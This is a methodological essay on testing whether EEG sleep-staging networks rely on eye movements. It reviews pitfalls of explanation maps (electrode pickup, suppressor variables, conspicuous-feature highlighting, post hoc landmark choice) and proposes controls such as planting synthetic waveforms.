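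These comparisons need stretches without eye movements. The implanted-electrode study detected an average of 3.7 movements per minute in REM sleep. Beer and colleagues located 5,556 in the roughly 5,700 minutes of REM sleep in their test set, or about one per minute. The sleepers and detection methods differ, so the lower rate does not prove that their detector missed any. But if it did, some supposedly quiet stretches would contain eye movements, and a real response would look too small. Manually checking a sample of quiet stretches would show how often this happens.

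### Voltage from the eye itself

"A signature of eye movements in the EEG" can mean brain activity that accompanies the movement or the eye's own voltage reaching the electrodes. Beer and colleagues set out to test whether the EEG contains signatures of eye movements that help to identify REM sleep, a question that covers both meanings.

EEG electrodes commonly pick up electrical activity from the eyes. *Seminar in Epileptology*, a review of normal and abnormal EEG patterns, describes artifacts from rapid eye movements in the frontal electrodes as a key element of REM sleep. Small spikes from the lateral rectus, the muscle that turns the eye outward, may accompany them. The sleep network received only 80 samples per second, which cannot represent frequencies above 40 cycles per second, so its input would lack much of this sharp muscle activity but retain the slower voltage shift from the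 turning eye.

That shift can enter a channel through either of its electrodes. Each EEG channel in the experiment measured the voltage at an electrode at the center of one side of the head minus the voltage at a reference electrode near the opposite ear. The C4 channel was C4 (right side) minus A1 (left ear), and the C3 channel was C3 (left side) minus A2 (right ear). Suppose a glance to the left raises the voltage by 6 microvolts at A1 and 2 at C3, and lowers it by the same amounts at A2 and C4. The C4 channel then changes by −2 − 6 = −8 microvolts, and the C3 channel by 2 − (−6) = +8. In each channel, the reference electrode contributes 6 of the 8 microvolts.

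A glance to the right reverses both signs, so the researcher can use the EOG to sort the eye movements by direction, then average the EEG for each direction. A part of the signal that reverses is probably pickup, while a part that stays the same more likely comes from the brain. The activation map is less useful for this comparison because a network can learn to respond to deflections of either sign, so equal peaks for both directions would not rule out pickup.

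Adding the pickup to a different recording would isolate its effect better. The researcher takes the EOG trace of an eye movement, scales it to the size and sign measured in each EEG channel, and adds it to a quiet REM segment from another sleeper. The resulting segment contains the eye's voltage but none of the brain activity that accompanied the original movement. If the constrained network's map rises where the trace was added, pickup alone can produce the peak.

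The reverse procedure estimates how much of the EOG reaches each EEG channel and subtracts it from the original recording. A peak that remains would suggest another source. This test is less conclusive because EOG electrodes also record some brain activity, which the subtraction may partly remove.

The review of dreaming research reports similar brain potentials around eye movements in waking people, so those movements don't offer a simpler comparison. Waking recordings would still be useful for testing whether a network relies on pickup. Beer and colleagues dropped all waking segments from their data, so their network never had to distinguish REM sleep from a person looking around. A network that relied on pickup might classify that person as being in REM sleep. It would be using eye movements, but the finding would be more about what electrodes record than about the sleeping brain.

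### A signal that helps to cancel noise

A network may also use a signal that says nothing about the label, because it helps to remove noise from another input. Statisticians call such a signal a suppressor variable. Suppose z is the label and d is noise, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and unrelated to the other. The classifier receives two inputs:

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d.

With x₁ alone, the classifier is always right when the input is 2 or −2 and right half the time when it is 0, so its overall accuracy is 75%. With both inputs, weights of 1 and −1 give x₁ − x₂ = z, which is always right. The two weights are equal in size even though x₂ on its own contains no information about the label.

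Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed a version of this problem with normally distributed noise. XAI, or explainable AI, here means methods that score how important each input is to a model. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With c = 0.9 and noise three times as large in x₁ as in x₂, the useless input's weight is 2.7 times the size of the informative one's.

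Derivations for this classifier show that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give x₂ some importance. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the examples and measures the loss of accuracy, does too. In the simple example, shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. A few methods give x₂ exactly zero importance because they account for how the inputs vary together. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance of each input with the classifier's output. Here the output is z, which has zero covariance with x₂.

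The same problem appears in simple images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) uses generated 8-by-8-pixel images in which only the left half contains information about the class. A distractor unrelated to the class affects the upper left and upper right corners. Many explanation methods highlighted the upper right corner, and some rated it much more important than the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor.

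Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such methods cannot reliably support scientific discovery. They also warn against checking a map by deleting the inputs it highlights, because deleting x₂ makes the classifier less accurate and so appears to confirm that x₂ is informative. The replacement test for eye movements could mislead a researcher in the same way.

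Methods that credit x₂ can be right about the model, which answers part of this criticism. The classifier does use x₂, since changing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output. That meets Su and Zhang's definition of use by intervention, and a developer who dropped x₂ as irrelevant would damage the classifier. Haufe and colleagues themselves list finding all the inputs a model uses as a legitimate purpose. However, it is a mistake to infer that x₂ is informative about the label.

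The result of an intervention also depends on what the researcher changes.

| Change | Classifier's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | z | 100% |
| Set x₂ to 0 | z + d | 75% |
| Remove the noise d from both inputs | z | 100% |

The classifier depends on the second input, but its answer does not depend on the event that caused the noise. In the sleep recordings, a network could similarly cancel much of the eye-movement signal by adding the two EEG channels, because horizontal eye movements have opposite signs in them. Editing only one channel would upset this cancellation and change the score, but editing both the way an eye movement affects them would not. The replacement test should therefore edit both channels at once, with a one-channel edit as a comparison.

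A class activation map handles some suppressors correctly because it adds up the contributions of all 512 curves at each time step. Noise and its correction leave no peak if they cancel at the same time step, but they can leave one if they fall at different time steps. For example, the slow deflection from an eye movement might resemble a slow wave, which is evidence for non-REM sleep. Suppose this lowers the REM map by 1 at each of four surrounding time steps, and the network corrects for it by adding 4 at the movement itself. The map then has a clear peak at the eye movement, but the total effect on the score is zero. Adding up the original, unrescaled map over a few seconds around each eye movement would reveal this cancellation.

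Eye movements occur mainly in REM sleep, so they are informative about the label and unlikely to be pure suppressors. A network could use them as evidence and also correct for the disturbance they cause. The sum over the surrounding seconds measures the net effect of both.

### Maps that highlight conspicuous events

An activation map may peak at a large or unusual waveform whether or not the network relies on it. If the map highlights every conspicuous event, it cannot show which ones the network uses.

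Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn to use it as a shortcut. The networks were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognize dog breeds.

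They then measured reliance directly by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any of the signals. This gave them two groups of networks whose reliance they knew before they looked at any maps.

They applied four map methods to both groups and scored the similarity of pairs of maps, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated maps score close to 0. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the bone-age task.

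| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map and an ideal map showing only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal and reliant networks, both given images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal and reliant networks, both given images without it | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but also in normal networks, where their similarity to the ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the ideal map better in normal networks (0.76) than in those that relied on the tag (0.71). The maps hardly showed the blurred background, although networks relied on it.

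Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal, and showed each participant either one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. For classifiers with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. Among participants who weren't warned, it was 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for people who were warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies.

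A researcher who suspects eye movements has already identified the signal, which removes one of the difficulties in that study but not the false alarms. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, suggests that false alarms can be severe. The researchers made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

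They then applied five map methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained on pictures without watermarks produced maps that highlighted it, as did a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network.

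The networks' accuracy showed which of them relied on the watermark, but the maps did not. Networks trained with the informative watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on pictures similar to their training data and only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets.

Other researchers have had more success with maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that grouping similar maps has uncovered real shortcuts, including photographers' watermarks that influenced a horse detector. Clark and colleagues' tests included the method and settings behind the watermark finding. Their maps highlighted the watermark when it was informative, as the earlier maps had, but also when it was not. A map can therefore highlight a real shortcut and still be weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

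Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues more directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from an explanation which group a network belonged to, and tested it on held-out networks. When the explanations were maps, its accuracy was at least 98.7% on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and 72 to 83% on simpler flat shapes.

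On the three-dimensional shapes, it remained at least 98.4% accurate for pictures that lacked the planted signal and belonged to another class. A person would find no obvious clue in the maps of those pictures. Maps evidently contain information about reliance, but extracting it required many networks whose reliance the researchers already knew. This is compatible with the finding that people looking at a few maps cannot reliably detect reliance.

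None of these experiments used EEG, and the two critical studies used map methods other than class activation maps. Adebayo and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to time series. Still, a large deflection tends to produce large outputs in a convolutional network, so a map may peak there even if the classifier doesn't rely on the deflection. Subtracting the non-REM map from the REM map helps if the deflection raises both maps equally.

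As a stronger control, a researcher could train the same architecture to tell light from deep non-REM sleep, a task in which rapid eye movements have little or no role. The researcher would then run the trained network on REM segments and average its maps around the eye movements. A similar peak would suggest that such networks respond to the waveform because it is conspicuous.

A map can also miss a classifier's reliance on a signal when that signal is absent from the input. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures, and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause in those pictures because there was no patch to highlight. Similarly, a sleep network might choose non-REM because the eyes stay still, but a segment without eye movements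 has no landmarks to align on.

### Choosing the landmark after seeing the maps

The more landmarks a researcher tries, the more likely it is that at least one will have a peak by chance. With a 5% threshold and three unrelated landmarks, the probability of at least one false peak is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Trying two penalty strengths and two window widths for each landmark makes 12 combinations, and the probability would be 46% if their results were independent.

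Beer and colleagues report maps for three events in the sleep recordings. They present eye movements as the hypothesis under test and slow waves as a check on the removal, and they add spindles in an appendix. They do not report whether they examined other events. They also had to change how they weighted the penalty, since no fixed value gave a suitable sleep network. Their stated criteria for choosing a network were classification accuracy and independence from band power. Both are suitable because neither depends on the peak, and choosing the network with the clearest peak would make the peak nearly worthless as evidence.

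The simplest control is to fix the landmark, the time window and the rule for detecting a peak before computing any maps. If the researcher explores several landmarks, the chance baseline has to include all of them. To build that baseline, the researcher puts the landmarks on a common scale, then takes the tallest peak across all of them from each random repeat.

A peak found by exploration can also be tested on new data. The sleep experiment used only 5% of each recording, so the rest could serve as a quick check. Recordings from other sleepers would be better, because a coincidence in one person's brain activity may recur throughout the night.

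### Planting a signal of known strength

Researchers can plant an artificial waveform in the EEG to measure the error rates of the whole procedure, from training the constrained network to declaring a peak, as well as to help interpret a missing peak. Beer and colleagues tested their method on signals known to help predict the label, but nobody knew in advance whether their networks used them. Researchers can control whether a planted signal is informative and check whether the network uses it.

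For the sleep network, the steps would be:

1. **Build a waveform.** Give it the same length and strength as the average EEG trace at an eye movement, but a different shape, and insert it at recorded times.
2. **Make three training sets.** Put the waveform in 80% of REM and 20% of non-REM segments in one set, in half of each in another, and in none in the third.
3. **Train several constrained networks on each set.** Use the same penalty and training length as in the real experiment.
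4. **Measure reliance.** Insert the waveform into new segments without it and record how much the REM score changes.
5. **Run the full test.** Insert the waveform into the test segments for all the networks, and count how often each group has a significant peak at the waveform.

The result is a detection rate for networks that rely on the waveform and a false-alarm rate for those that do not. Interpreting a peak requires both rates. Suppose peaks appear in 16 of 20 networks that rely on the waveform and 4 of 20 that do not. A peak is then four times as likely in the first group, and a researcher who started with even odds should now put the probability of reliance at 80%. If the counts were 18 and 12, the detection rate would be higher, but a peak would raise the probability only to 60%.

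These rates are uncertain when few networks are tested. If 20 networks that don't rely on the signal were tested and none had a peak, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The strength of the signal also matters. As the hospital tag and the blurred background show, a method that finds an obvious signal may miss a diffuse one. Repeating the experiment at half and twice the original strength would show how faint a signal the procedure can detect. Success with a waveform ten times as large as the eye-movement trace would be little evidence that the procedure can detect the trace itself.

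A researcher can test for errors caused by companion events by planting two waveforms, only one of which is informative about sleep stage. The uninformative waveform follows most instances of the informative one by half a second, but also appears alone often enough that it has no relation to sleep stage. Aligning the maps on the uninformative waveform then shows how often the procedure wrongly identifies a companion event as a cue.

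The table lists the six rival explanations for a peak at eye movements.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Short bursts in the removed bands | An equal peak at moments with the same short-term band power but no eye movement | Match moments on one-second band power, or shuffle the phases |
| Companion brain event | A taller, narrower peak in maps aligned on the companion | Compare alignments, and examine each event when it occurs alone |
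| The eye's own voltage | A peak when a scaled EOG trace is added to quiet EEG | Transplant the trace, or subtract the EOG's share from the EEG |
| Noise cancellation | Little net effect on the score, despite the peak | Sum the unrescaled map around the event, and edit both channels together |
| Conspicuous waveform | A similar peak in networks that do not rely on eye movements | Train a normal network, and plant an uninformative waveform |
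| Landmark chosen afterward | No peak in new recordings | Fix the landmark in advance, or include every landmark in the chance baseline |
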